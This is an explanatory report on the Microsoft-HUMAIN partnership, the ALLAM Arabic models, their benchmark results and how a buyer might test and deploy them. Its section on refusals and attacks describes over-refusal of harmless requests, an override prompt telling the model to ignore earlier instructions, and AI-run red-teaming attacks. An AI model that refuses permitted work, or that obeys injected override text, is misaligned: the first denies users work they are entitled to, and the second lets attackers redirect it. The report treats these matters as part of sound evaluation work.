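# The Microsoft and HUMAIN partnership: ALLAM in Foundry and Copilot, and the HUMAIN ONE bundle

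## The two companies and what they announced in August 2026

In late August 2026, Microsoft and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-controlled AI company, announced a long-term collaboration to sell AI to businesses and public bodies, first in Saudi Arabia and then elsewhere in the Middle East and Africa. HUMAIN would offer ALLAM, its family of Arabic and English language models, through Microsoft's AI platforms. Engineers from both companies would work within customers' teams. The companies would also sell Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, in a package with HUMAIN ONE, which lets employees reach company applications and data through one AI interface. Most of this was only planned at the time, so the exact wording of the companies' two press releases matters to anyone deciding whether to buy.

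### HUMAIN, its owners and its money

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN in May 2025. The company divides its business into four areas: data centres, cloud platforms and computing infrastructure, AI models, and applications. The first two build and rent out computing capacity, and nearly all of HUMAIN's known fundraising is for them. The Microsoft partnership draws mainly on the models and applications. ALLAM is older than HUMAIN and began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency. By September 2026, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), HUMAIN-branded products also included a chatbot, a line of computers (Horizon) and HUMAIN ONE, and the company had formed partnerships with Nvidia, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Qualcomm, AMD, Cisco, Adobe and xAI as well as Microsoft.

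HUMAIN now has two state-backed shareholders, PIF with 51% and Aramco, the national oil company, with 49%. In October 2025 they signed a non-binding term sheet for Aramco to buy a significant minority stake, and at about the same time PIF moved another of its AI businesses, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into HUMAIN. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported the completion on 1 November 2026. Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. In a joint statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Saudi Aramco takes 49% stake in state-backed AI company Humain*, the owners tied the investment to growing demand for AI computing. Aramco also plans to use HUMAIN's services in its own operations.

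HUMAIN needs far more than Aramco's cash. In November its stated goal was 3 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Two months earlier, its roadmap was 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, according to Hancock (2026), *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Either HUMAIN raised its 2030 target by more than half in the autumn or the two figures count different things. Both are more than four times the 467 megawatts that the whole kingdom had in early 2026, an official figure cited by Hancock. In May two unnamed sources told Reuters that 2 gigawatts could require at least 20 billion riyals ($5.33 billion) of financing (*Saudi Arabia's Humain picks Goldman Sachs to advise on data centre financing*).

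HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants outside funding to cover much of this. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) describes his approach as signing customers first, then using their contracts to attract debt and outside equity. One planned source is a fund that would start at $2.5 billion. Citing Bloomberg, Asharq Al-Awsat's *بعد عام من كشف خطط الإدراج... «هيوماين» تستقطب متخصصين تحضيراً لطرحها* reported that the fund would pay for 250 megawatts of capacity, with room to grow to about 1 gigawatt, and that it still needed the Saudi market regulator's approval.

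A share listing is the longer-term part of the same effort. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and in September 2026 he advertised for a small team to prepare the offering. The advertisement gave no date, size or exchange, and Asharq Al-Awsat cautioned that it did not mean formal steps with regulators had begun. Martin (2026) reported in *HUMAIN prepares to go public* that PIF has been pressing the companies it created to depend less on state funding. Kurt Davis Jr, a financing adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a 2029 listing would come in the middle of construction, with most of HUMAIN's capital spending still ahead.

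For a customer, HUMAIN is a young, state-backed Saudi supplier that has to show lenders and future shareholders that demand exists. The contracts in Amin's financing model are for computing capacity, so software licences would probably not be worth much as security for loans. They would still help HUMAIN make its case to investors in a listing, which is a reason for some caution about round targets for users and devices.

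Microsoft already sells to much of the market that HUMAIN wants to reach. It plans to invest more than $10 billion across Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait between now and 2030, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). It also had ties to both of HUMAIN's shareholders, PIF and Aramco. PIF signed a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft and SITE, a Saudi technology company, to explore cloud services that meet the kingdom's security and data requirements. Aramco has a separate memorandum with Microsoft on industrial AI and digital skills.

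### Models, agents and Microsoft's platforms

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is often part of a word. ALLAM is a family of language models that specialise in Arabic. On its own, a language model cannot look up an invoice or send an email.

It needs surrounding software for that. An agent is software in which a model carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data. An agent for supplier queries might read an incoming letter, search the finance system for the matching order, draft a reply and hold it until a clerk approves it. The model reads and writes, while the agent's other parts determine which systems the agent can reach and what it may do there. An agent can therefore work poorly even when its Arabic model is good.

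Azure is Microsoft's cloud, a network of data centres where customers rent computing power, storage and software. Developers use Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry), which runs on Azure, to pick a model from a catalogue, adapt it, run it and build agents with it. Microsoft sells some of these models itself and other providers sell the rest, which affects whose contract the customer signs.

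Most office workers will see Microsoft 365 Copilot rather than Foundry. Copilot is a paid assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and it can draw on an organisation's own files and messages. Workers can also use it to reach agents that the organisation has set up for particular jobs.

HUMAIN has not published the technical route, but the parts could fit together as in this example. A ministry's developers would deploy ALLAM in Foundry, build an agent that answers questions about procurement rules, and connect it to Copilot. An official using Teams would ask a question in Arabic, the agent would find the relevant rule, and ALLAM, running in the cloud, would write the reply.

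Copilot summarises meetings and drafts emails with models that Microsoft selects, and neither release includes a plan to replace them with ALLAM. Under the plan HUMAIN describes, an organisation that wants better Arabic throughout its office software would get it only in the agents it builds with ALLAM.

### 26 August: models, agents and engineers

HUMAIN (2026) issued the first release on 26 August, under a headline about AI transformation "in Saudi Arabia and beyond", and described the plan it announced as the first milestone in a long-term strategic collaboration. The companies "intend" to make ALLAM available through Foundry, where organisations "could" use the models to build, customise and deploy applications and agents. An earlier version of ALLAM reached Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024.

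The passage on Copilot is even more conditional. Organisations "would be able to" create specialised agents there that use ALLAM's Arabic. HUMAIN calls these agents "mission-critical", but they have no launch date, and the release contains none of the commitments on uptime and support that a buyer should want behind such a strong term.

The announcement uses an unqualified "will" only for the engineering teams. HUMAIN's AI experts and Microsoft's forward deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's team to build and launch a system, will help customers choose uses for AI, fit it into existing work, configure it and move from trials to full production. They will cover a range of Microsoft technologies as well as ALLAM. A customer could therefore, in principle, use the engineers without the Arabic model, and this work does not have to wait for ALLAM to reach Foundry. HUMAIN did not disclose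 the number of engineers or who would pay for them.

The executives' quotations go further than the text around them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, used the present tense: "we're helping organizations across Saudi Arabia build AI that understands local language and context". Amin was more careful about ALLAM, mentioning only "plans" to bring it to Microsoft's products. But he also promised a much broader set of capabilities over the coming months and pointed readers to LEAP, the technology fair about to open in Riyadh.

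### 31 August: the bundle and the PC

Fast Company Middle East's *Global tech companies deepened their AI investments in Saudi Arabia* (2026) put the investments, partnerships and computing agreements announced in the opening days of the LEAP fair at around $15 billion. At the fair, HUMAIN (2026) issued the second release, which widened the collaboration from models and engineers to office software and hardware.

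The companies "intend to offer" HUMAIN ONE with Microsoft 365 as an "AI productivity bundle". The bundle would include Copilot and what Microsoft calls its IQ capabilities, which give AI context from an organisation's own work and data. HUMAIN describes HUMAIN ONE as a layer of agents through which employees work with business applications, data and workflows. The argument for combining the two products is that this would bring together workplace context (documents, messages, meetings) and business context. Modules for human resources, finance, procurement and IT are part of "further plans", so the first version may not cover those departments.

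HUMAIN set an initial target of one million users for the bundle across the Middle East and Africa. It did not give a year for the target or define a user. A user could be someone with a paid licence, someone who opens the software every week, or an employee whose organisation already had Microsoft 365 and added HUMAIN ONE, and these definitions would give very different totals.

The release also introduced the HUMAIN AI PC, a Windows computer for businesses. It combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor and a neural processing unit, a chip designed for AI calculations, so that some AI work can run on the machine and the rest in the cloud. The PC has the firmest timetable in either announcement. HUMAIN planned to open sales to businesses on 20 September 2026 and set an initial target of one million PCs by 2030. It said the PC would provide access to Windows and "HUMAIN AI capabilities",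 but did not specify whether any ALLAM model would run on the device.

The table sets out the main items with the wording that HUMAIN chose for each.

| Item | Release | Wording | Deadline or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLAM in Foundry | 26 August | "intend to make" available | None |
| Copilot agents that use ALLAM | 26 August | "would be able to create" | None |
| Joint engineering teams | 26 August | "will work alongside" customers | None |
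| Further work on productivity, devices, models, infrastructure and joint sales | 26 August | "intend to explore" | None |
| HUMAIN ONE and Microsoft 365 bundle | 31 August | "intend to offer"; "initially targeting" | One million users; no deadline |
| HR, finance, procurement and IT modules | 31 August | "further plans include" | None |
| Help with deploying the bundle | 31 August | "intend to support" | None |
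| HUMAIN AI PC | 31 August | "plans to make" available; "initial target" | On sale to businesses from 20 September 2026; one million PCs by 2030 |

### Terms that the releases leave open

Neither release includes a price for ALLAM, the engineers, the bundle or the PC, so no one could draw up a budget from the announcements. Neither includes a launch date for the bundle or for ALLAM in Foundry. HUMAIN did not name the ALLAM versions it would supply. Models within one family can differ widely in size, cost and ability, so a test of one version may reveal little about another. HUMAIN also did not say whether it or Microsoft would be the seller in Foundry's catalogue.

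Azure would host the bundle, but HUMAIN did not name the Azure region. Microsoft announced at the same fair that it would open a region in Saudi Arabia in November, according to *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026), from MCIT, the Saudi communications ministry. Because HUMAIN did not say whether the bundle would use that region, customers cannot infer from Azure hosting alone that their data would stay in the kingdom.

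The releases disclose no contract value, minimum purchase or revenue split, and they do not mention exclusivity. The companies' other partnerships suggest little exclusivity. On 24 August, two days before the first release, Mistral (2026), a French AI developer, announced a strategic collaboration with HUMAIN on sovereign AI, which is AI that a country controls to some degree. AWS, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, expanded its partnership with HUMAIN at LEAP, according to MCIT. Microsoft also works with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Customers therefore have some reason to ask HUMAIN about getting ALLAM outside Azure, and no reason to assume that ALLAM will be their only choice for Arabic AI on Azure.

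HUMAIN issued both releases through PR Newswire, a distribution service for company announcements. Each ends with a notice that actual results may differ materially from forward-looking statements and that HUMAIN has no obligation to update them. Microsoft does not appear to have published either text on its own sites. It plainly supports the collaboration in general terms. Smith and Naim Yazbeck, Microsoft's president for the Middle East and Africa, supplied quotations, and in a blog post of 23 September the company counted HUMAIN among its regional partners. Asianet Newsable's account of that post, *Microsoft Commits More Than $10B To Middle East Through 2030*, lists HUMAIN with G42, QAI and the government of Kuwait in a passage on responsible AI, cloud services and Arabic and multilingual AI. It doesn't mention ALLAM or the bundle. A buyer would do better to rely on Microsoft's catalogue,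 price lists and contracts for product commitments than on either release.

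## Testing whether ALLAM suits the Arabic work at hand

Since HUMAIN has not named the versions meant for Foundry, buyers can only judge by the ALLAM models already released. Outsiders have mostly tested the one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which trails recent general-purpose models on most Arabic tests. They have tested the 34-billion-parameter model behind HUMAIN's chatbot much less. Published scores are enough to rule out some uses of the smaller model, but buyers considering the larger one or a successor will have to test it themselves.

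### How SDAIA built ALLAM

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If the developers built that vocabulary from mostly English text, a common English word is usually one token, while an Arabic word may break into single letters or even bytes. Arabic can also attach a conjunction, a preposition and a possessive to a noun, so "and with their book" is one written word.

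*ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024), the paper by the SDAIA team behind the first models, describes how splitting words into more tokens makes the training text longer, forces the model to produce more tokens for every word, and leaves room for less text in the context window. A 4,096-token window holds about 1,000 words at four tokens a word and about 2,000 at two. If a supplier charges by the token, the tokeniser that uses four tokens a word also doubles the bill for the same text.

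For ALLaM-1, the team started from Llama 2, Meta's open model, whose vocabulary had this problem. They trained a separate tokeniser on Arabic and added the pieces that Llama's vocabulary lacked. The model had no embedding (the list of numbers that represents a piece) for any of these additions. So the team split each new piece with the old tokeniser and used the average of the fragments' embeddings as its starting point. The model learned much faster this way than from random numbers.

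They then continued Llama's training on 1.2 trillion tokens for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 600 billion for a 70-billion-parameter one. A model that trains heavily on a new language tends to lose its old one, so English and computer code made up 55% of the mixture. Good Arabic text was scarce, and half of the 540 billion Arabic tokens were machine-translated from English. The other half came from Arabic websites, books and news. The translations helped the models keep their English, but much of what ALLAM learned in Arabic therefore came from English-language sources. This makes its fluency in Arabic weak evidence that it knows much about local institutions.

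The team trained ALLaM-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from scratch, first on 4 trillion English tokens and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. They started with English alone because, in trials with small models, starting with both languages sometimes slowed learning in both or weakened the English. Only about a tenth of ALLaM-2's training tokens were Arabic.

After this stage a model can continue a text but is poor at doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning corrects that with examples of requests and good answers. The SDAIA team began with 12 million examples, discarded half in a quality check, and found that the smaller set worked about as well. They then used preference tuning, which takes a request with an accepted and a rejected answer and trains the model to make the accepted one more probable relative to the other. People checked 25,854 of these examples, on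 topics including religion, Middle Eastern culture, illegal activities and human rights, so this stage shaped much of what ALLAM refuses to discuss and how it treats sensitive subjects.

### The versions and how to reach them

| Model | Parameters | Context window | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-1-13b-instruct | 13 billion | 4,096 tokens | IBM's AI platform |
| ALLaM-1 70B | 70 billion | Not stated | Results in the 2024 paper |
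| ALLaM-2-7b-instruct | 7 billion | 4,096 tokens | Model card on Azure |
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview | 7 billion | 4,096 tokens | Free download from Hugging Face |
| ALLAM 34B | 34 billion | Not stated | HUMAIN Chat |

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models have a window of 4,096 tokens, which has to hold the instructions, the source text and the answer together. This limits an application to short documents and rules out reviewing a long contract in one pass.

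HUMAIN launched ALLAM 34B with HUMAIN Chat in August 2025, at first only in Saudi Arabia. In its launch statement, HUMAIN (2025) credited more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators with refining the model, and cited a check by Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, as proof that ALLAM was the most advanced Arabic model from the Arab world. The statement contains no scores. Cohere is also HUMAIN's business partner, and Middle East AI News (2026) lists an agreement between them to build Arabic models. In October 2025, HUMAIN's product page, *POWERING THE NEXT GENERATION OF AI*, still listed an API, which lets developers use a model in their own software, as "coming soon".

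A buyer may also come across humain-m3, which is not an ALLAM model. HUMAIN (2026) announced it on 3 September, a week after the first announcement of the Microsoft partnership. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, made it for HUMAIN by further training its own 428-billion-parameter model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. HUMAIN offered it as a research preview on its own platform, HUMAIN Node, and aimed to release the weights (the file of parameters that lets anyone run a model) in October, after safety training. In *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, Alhamawi (2026) reports that HUMAIN also planned an open-weight model of 3 trillion parameters for December. Neither announcement of the Microsoft partnership mentions these models, so their scores don't show what Foundry customers would get.

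### The developers' own results

The scores in SDAIA's *ALLaM-2-7b-instruct*, the model card on Azure, date from 2024. The model scored higher than GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on some tests and lower on others.

| Test | Content | ALLaM-2-7b-instruct (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic MMLU | 14,575 exam questions written in Arabic, 40 subjects | 69.15 | 66.83 |
| ACVA | 8,710 true-or-false statements on Arab culture, written by GPT-3.5 | 78.2 | 72.51 |
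| IEN, multiple choice | 10,435 questions on the Saudi school curriculum | 90.8 | 91.75 |
| ETEC | 1,188 questions from the Saudi education evaluation commission | 67.0 | 80.07 |
| AraMath | 600 mathematical word problems | 41.5 | 58.83 |

ALLAM came out ahead on two of the card's nine tests, the first two in the table. It nearly matched GPT-4o on Saudi schoolwork, which is impressive for a model small enough to run on one GPU. But it was 13 points behind on ETEC, which uses Saudi exam questions, and 17 points behind on AraMath. All five tests are multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence of how well a model writes, for example when drafting a polite refusal to a supplier.

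The developers ran this comparison themselves, so they chose the tests, wrote the prompts and set the scoring rules. Those choices can affect scores more than the differences between models do. In a later model card, for HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, GPT-4o scores 79.02 on Arabic MMLU, 12 points more than before, while the newer ALLAM scores 67.78. ALLAM thus went from leading GPT-4o on this test to trailing it by 11 points. GPT-4o's scores on two other tests are identical in both cards, which suggests that the developers changed how they prompted it or read its answers on Arabic MMLU. They graded closed models by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected.

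SDAIA keeps the ETEC questions private, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data, but nobody else can check the result. Still, the figure is easier to believe because SDAIA published a heavy loss on its own test.

The later card also compares ALLAM with open models of known size. Averaged over the Arabic tests, the 7-billion-parameter ALLAM scored 64.42. A Qwen model of the same size, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 60.55, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 71.26. Arabic training therefore helped at equal size, but doubling the size of a good general model helped more. ALLAM did worst at following instructions exactly, such as a limit on length or a required format. It met every instruction in 31% of prompts, against 69% for the larger Qwen.

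Bari and colleagues also asked people to judge conversations, which is closer to office use. They wrote 70 two-turn exchanges in Arabic on subjects such as health, history and coding, and three evaluators compared each pair of answers. The 13-billion-parameter ALLAM won more often than it lost against a much larger Jais, an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi, and against two Cohere models, but GPT-4 ranked first. A year later, in an outside test reported in aiXplain's *Arabic Benchmark Report May 2025 v2.1* (2025), GPT-4.1 led and ALLAM 7B came close to the leading closed models.

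### ALLAM 34B through its chat window

The main outside evidence on the 34-billion-parameter model is one small study, *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025). HUMAIN offered no API or weights, so Nacar typed 23 prompts into HUMAIN Chat five times each. Three AI models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, graded the 115 answers from 1 to 5. Writing tasks and switching between Arabic and English each averaged 4.92, formal Arabic 4.74, reasoning 4.64 and dialects 4.21.

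These are high marks, but Nacar tested no other model, so they can't show whether ALLAM 34B is better than its rivals. Asking the same question five times also adds much less information than asking five different questions. The regional dialect scores are about 3.8 for Egyptian and for the Saudi dialects Najdi (spoken around Riyadh) and Hijazi (around Jeddah), 3.3 for Moroccan and 2.73 for Levantine. All five are well below the stated average of 4.21, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

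Nacar's examples are more useful than the averages. A Najdi question about the weather in Riyadh often got a correct report in English. A Hijazi question about the news in Jeddah got a long bulletin in formal Arabic, and a casual Egyptian greeting often got a stock self-introduction. The model had understood the Saudi questions but did not reply in the dialect. The AI judges nevertheless gave perfect marks for dialect fidelity in all three varieties. Nacar reports that human reviewers largely agreed with the AI judges but gives no figures. A company that wants a chatbot to sound like its customers should not rely on AI judges alone to check its dialect.

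### The 7-billion model against its 2026 rivals

The most detailed recent comparison is in *Jais 3* (2026), a competitor's technical report on the newest Jais models. It compares ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview with models of similar size and with much larger closed ones. The Jais models come from Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the chip company Cerebras, and Inception42, part of the Emirati group G42. Gemma is Google's family of open models. All scores are percentages.

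| Test | ALLaM-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Jais-3-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic MMLU | 71.2 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 93.9 |
| Law of the United Arab Emirates | 61.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 65.9 | 80.6 |
| Following Arabic instructions | 48.0 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Exam questions in five dialects | 56.6 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 93.9 |
| Everyday culture, 13 countries | 77.7 | 80.4 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
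| Interpreting Arabic poetry | 66.7 | 58.2 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Checking claims about the Qur'an and Hadith | 78.4 | 59.3 | 67.5 | 74.9 | 74.0 |

The gaps are widest in following instructions and in dialects, which matter a great deal in customer service, and narrower in law, culture and poetry. On claims about the Qur'an and Hadith (the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad), ALLAM beat every model near its size and GPT-5.6 Sol. But that test has only 231 questions after corrections, so ALLAM's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes to ten answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 83.6.

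Arabic normally leaves out its short vowels, but schoolbooks and religious texts often mark them. When the testers added the marks to the same exam questions, ALLAM's score fell by 9 points and Jais-3-7B's by less than 2. ALLAM also did badly at converting Egyptian and Moroccan dialect between Arabic script and the Latin letters many people use in chat messages. ALLAM 34B handled Nacar's single prompt of this kind without trouble, so this weakness may be limited to the older model.

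Jais's developers ran the comparison and had an interest in the outcome. They also let reasoning models think at length before answering, which takes more time and money, while ALLaM-7B answers directly. Still, Qwen and Gemma are not their products, and both beat ALLAM on most tests. It is fair to conclude that the free 7-billion-parameter model is now a poor default for general Arabic work, though the comparison doesn't cover ALLAM 34B.

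*Jais 3* also reports faults in Arabic tests themselves. Its developers had three leading AI models review questions that strong models had got wrong, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items because all three found a serious fault. In a medical test they removed 18%. One translated problem asks how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet several times. The answer key had 130, which is right for the 26 letters of English, but Arabic has 28, so the answer should be 140.

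Most other public comparisons come from parties with something to sell. In *HELM Arabic*, a ranking from Stanford University and the company Arabic.AI, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) found that general open models beat open ones specialised in Arabic, but cautioned that the specialised ones were more than a year old. Arabic.AI's own model came first in that ranking and in *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), which was designed for business use. According to Middle East AI News' *Stanford, Arabic.AI launch Arabic Enterprise AI benchmark*, the business ranking covers article writing, finance and Emirati law, and the winner got every financial multiple-choice question right. Stanford publishes all prompts and answers in these rankings, so outsiders can check them, but a Saudi bank would learn little from either about Saudi regulation.

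Models across the field handle some Arabic dialects poorly. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tested 16 models on translating English into 16 dialects, and many produced formal Arabic even when the prompt asked for a dialect. GPT-4.1-mini and Jais-2-70B did best. Naming the dialect in the prompt substantially improved the translations, so buyers should try this before they reject a model. A conference study of 19 open models, described in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects, retain English terms* (2026), also found large differences between dialects, in this case Saudi, Emirati, Egyptian, Syrian and Moroccan Arabic.

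### Refusals and attacks in Arabic

A model can fail on safety by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. AraTrust, a test within *HELM Arabic*, covers both. Its human-written questions for the Arab region include direct attacks, disguised attacks, and harmless requests that contain sensitive words.

Nacar gave ALLAM 34B an average of 4.54 for safety, and the model consistently refused prompts that tried to override its instructions. One prompt, which it refused every time, told it to ignore earlier instructions and write a random password. Those refusals show resistance to manipulation, but a random password is harmless, and an IT help desk would want the model to supply one. Nacar's scores don't distinguish between giving in to manipulation and refusing a harmless request.

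*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models as attackers to test how well other models stay faithful to a source text. Attacks on ALLAM succeeded in 12.7% of cases with BBC news articles and 6.8% with privacy policies. When Claude 3.5 was the attacker, the rate reached 24%. Such failures matter for any agent that answers questions from company documents.

Political topics are harder to assess from published work. Ismail (2025) reported in *Humain to launch ALLaM, 1st fully locally-built Arabic AI Model* that ALLAM has "cultural and political safeguards". HUMAIN is state-controlled, so those safeguards are likely to reflect Saudi law and official sensitivities. That may suit a ministry's help desk, but a newspaper, a university or a company with customers in several Arab countries could find that ALLAM declines legitimate questions or answers them from one government's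 point of view.

Customers who adapt a model also need to repeat the safety tests afterwards. *Jais 3* reports that a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful English requests fell by about 4 to 7 points after further training on instructions, mathematics, code and grammar, although none of that training was meant to weaken its refusals. On its Azure card, SDAIA tells developers to run rigorous safety tests for their own application and to add content filters.

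### Specialised or general

The best argument for a specialised model is that Arabic training still helps, even on top of a strong general model. The Jais 3 models began as general models that could already handle some Arabic, and further training raised their average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points. ALLAM's results on religious texts and a study of poetry also support this argument. In *Instruction-Guided Poetry Generation in Arabic and Its Dialects* (2026), ALLaM-7B outperformed Llama 3 and Fanar, a Qatari model, before any extra training, and it still ranked first after all of them had trained on poems. But the retrained Llama did better on rhyme in two of the three tasks. Small open models are also practical because an organisation can run them on its own machines and adapt them to its own vocabulary.

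The argument against ALLaM-7B is that general models have improved faster. Their training now includes large amounts of Arabic, and they are far better than ALLaM-7B at reasoning, following instructions and reading long documents. An official who needs a 60-page tender summarised in Arabic gets more from a model that can read all 60 pages than from one that writes more idiomatic Arabic but has a 4,096-token context window. HUMAIN's own work supports this view, since it built humain-m3 by adding Arabic to a general Chinese model. That model averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HUMAIN figures reported in Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*.

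On balance, the evidence favours models that combine Arabic training with a recent, strong base. ALLaM-7B has the Arabic training, but its base is old. It is therefore most useful to ask HUMAIN which model the Foundry version builds on and when its training ended. If it is the 2024 model, a buyer probably needs a specific reason to choose it, such as religious content or the need to run a small model locally. If it is ALLAM 34B or something newer, there is too little published evidence to decide, and a test is worth the money.

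### Running a test

A Saudi utility that wants an agent to draft replies to customers should begin by testing ALLAM on its own correspondence, because public benchmark questions may have leaked into training data and rarely resemble the job. aiXplain's *What it takes to benchmark Arabic AI fairly* also recommends this, and keeping the test questions hidden from the developers. aiXplain sells such testing and ran a human evaluation of ALLAM for HUMAIN, but the article doesn't give the results. The utility could draw 400 messages from the past year and remove names and account numbers. For factual questions, staff should write the correct answer and a second person should check it.

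The sample has to match the Arabic customers use. An even split might be 80 messages each in formal Arabic, Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian, and 80 that mix in English or use Latin letters. The utility should score each group separately. In aiXplain's speech recognition tests, one system ranked in the top two on Hijazi, Najdi and Emirati speech but in the bottom half on Egyptian, so an average would have misled a company in Cairo. The utility should also decide in advance whether it wants replies in dialect. Many organisations prefer to understand dialect but answer in simple formal Arabic, and the drift Nacar observed would hardly matter to them.

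The test should compare the exact ALLAM version on offer with a leading general model and a cheaper general one. A rival Arabic model such as Jais is a sensible fourth candidate. *Jais 2* (2026) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their training covered 17 dialects, and their licence allows commercial use. Every model should get the same instructions and background documents, and the testers should record the cost and time of each reply.

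Native speakers of the relevant dialect should compare two replies side by side, in random order and without the models' names. They pick the better one, or a tie, and note errors such as an invented fact, the wrong dialect or a missed instruction. Some messages should go to two graders, because frequent disagreement means the grading rules are unclear. An AI grader can grade additional replies once its choices match people's on a sample. It should not be one of the competing models, and ALLAM would be a risky choice in any case. In the red-teaming study, agreement between ALLAM's verdicts and those of other models was only 0.03 to 0.15, compared with up to 0.72 among general models. The low agreement could reflect a different cultural judgement or poor grading.

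Harmful and sensitive requests belong in a separate set, since a high score for letter writing shouldn't offset a dangerous answer. For the utility, the set might include requests for another customer's address and for instructions on tampering with a meter, as well as a pasted email containing text meant to override the agent's rules. Each needs a similar but harmless counterpart, such as a question about how meters detect tampering. Political requests could include criticism of a price rise, a question about a royal decree, and the same question about the Saudi, Egyptian and Emirati governments. Testers should write the requests in formal Arabic, dialect and English, and count harmful answers and needless refusals separately.

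### How much a win rate proves

Suppose the graders prefer ALLAM in 220 of the 400 pairs, a win rate of 55%. Chance alone would move that figure around if the utility had drawn 400 different messages. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times 0.45}{400}}\approx 0.049,$$

or about 5 points. The plausible range runs from just over 50% to just under 60%, so the result barely differs from a tie. It would be a weak reason to pay more for ALLAM, and about as weak a reason to reject it if the general model had won by the same amount.

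Ties widen the margin of error. If the graders call 100 pairs equal and ALLAM wins 55% of the other 300, the margin grows to 5.6 points and the range includes 50%. Results for single dialects are even less certain. With 80 messages the margin is about 11 points, so ALLAM would need to win roughly 61% of them for the range to exclude 50%. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages, so a utility that cares most about Hijazi speakers should collect more messages from them instead of enlarging every group. Running each message five times would show how consistent a model's answers are, but it wouldn't replace new messages.

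Safety results need the same caution. If a model gives no harmful answer to 100 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an agent that receives 1,000 such requests a year would fail 30 times.

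## Deploying ALLAM in Foundry and using it in a Copilot agent

In early December 2026, the only version of ALLAM clearly available in Microsoft's model catalogue was ALLaM-2-7b-instruct, from 2024. HUMAIN does not appear to have listed a newer one. The 2024 model should be enough to build a first Copilot agent and learn what the work involves, but its small context window makes it a poor choice for most document tasks.

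### One model since 2024

SDAIA and Microsoft announced ALLAM's general availability on Azure in September 2024, at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. According to Zawya (2024), SDAIA had also trained the model on Azure. SDAIA had built three sizes, but only the 7-billion-parameter version reached Azure customers, as Middle East AI News reported in *Saudi Arabia's Allam LLM now available on Microsoft Azure*. In the spring of 2026, SDAIA's page in Microsoft's catalogue, *SDAIA*, still showed only one model. The model card was online in late November and listed SDAIA, not HUMAIN, as the developer, so it makes sense to search for new versions under both names.

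HUMAIN's second release, on 31 August, said it still planned to bring ALLAM to Foundry (HUMAIN, 2026). Since then, the company has set a date only for its own platform. Alhamawi reported that in November HUMAIN's chief executive promised "the complete stack" of model, software and Saudi infrastructure for 15 December.

A new listing could offer a larger, more recently trained model with a longer context window, and it could change how customers pay for ALLAM and who supports it. HUMAIN could keep the weights of ALLAM 34B private by having Microsoft host the model and charging customers for use. Microsoft previously offered Jais 30B Chat as a hosted service on Azure, so customers did not have to run machines for it. A similar listing for ALLAM 34B would be a much bigger step than listing another small model that customers host themselves.

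### Who sells the model and who answers for it

Microsoft sells some models directly under its own Product Terms. It evaluates and supports these models and covers them with service-level agreements, which are commitments on matters such as uptime. Models from partners and the wider community make up most of the catalogue, and their providers usually validate, support and maintain them.

In contracts, models in the partner category are "Non-Microsoft Products". For those sold through Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's online shop for other companies' software, the provider sets the licence terms and the price. If a utility had to honour an answer from ALLAM that a customer's late fee doesn't apply, it should not assume that it could recover the money from Microsoft. It would have to check the model's licence, which may exclude such claims. On the ALLaM-2 model card, SDAIA warns that outputs may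 be wrong or outdated and says they are not its own statements.

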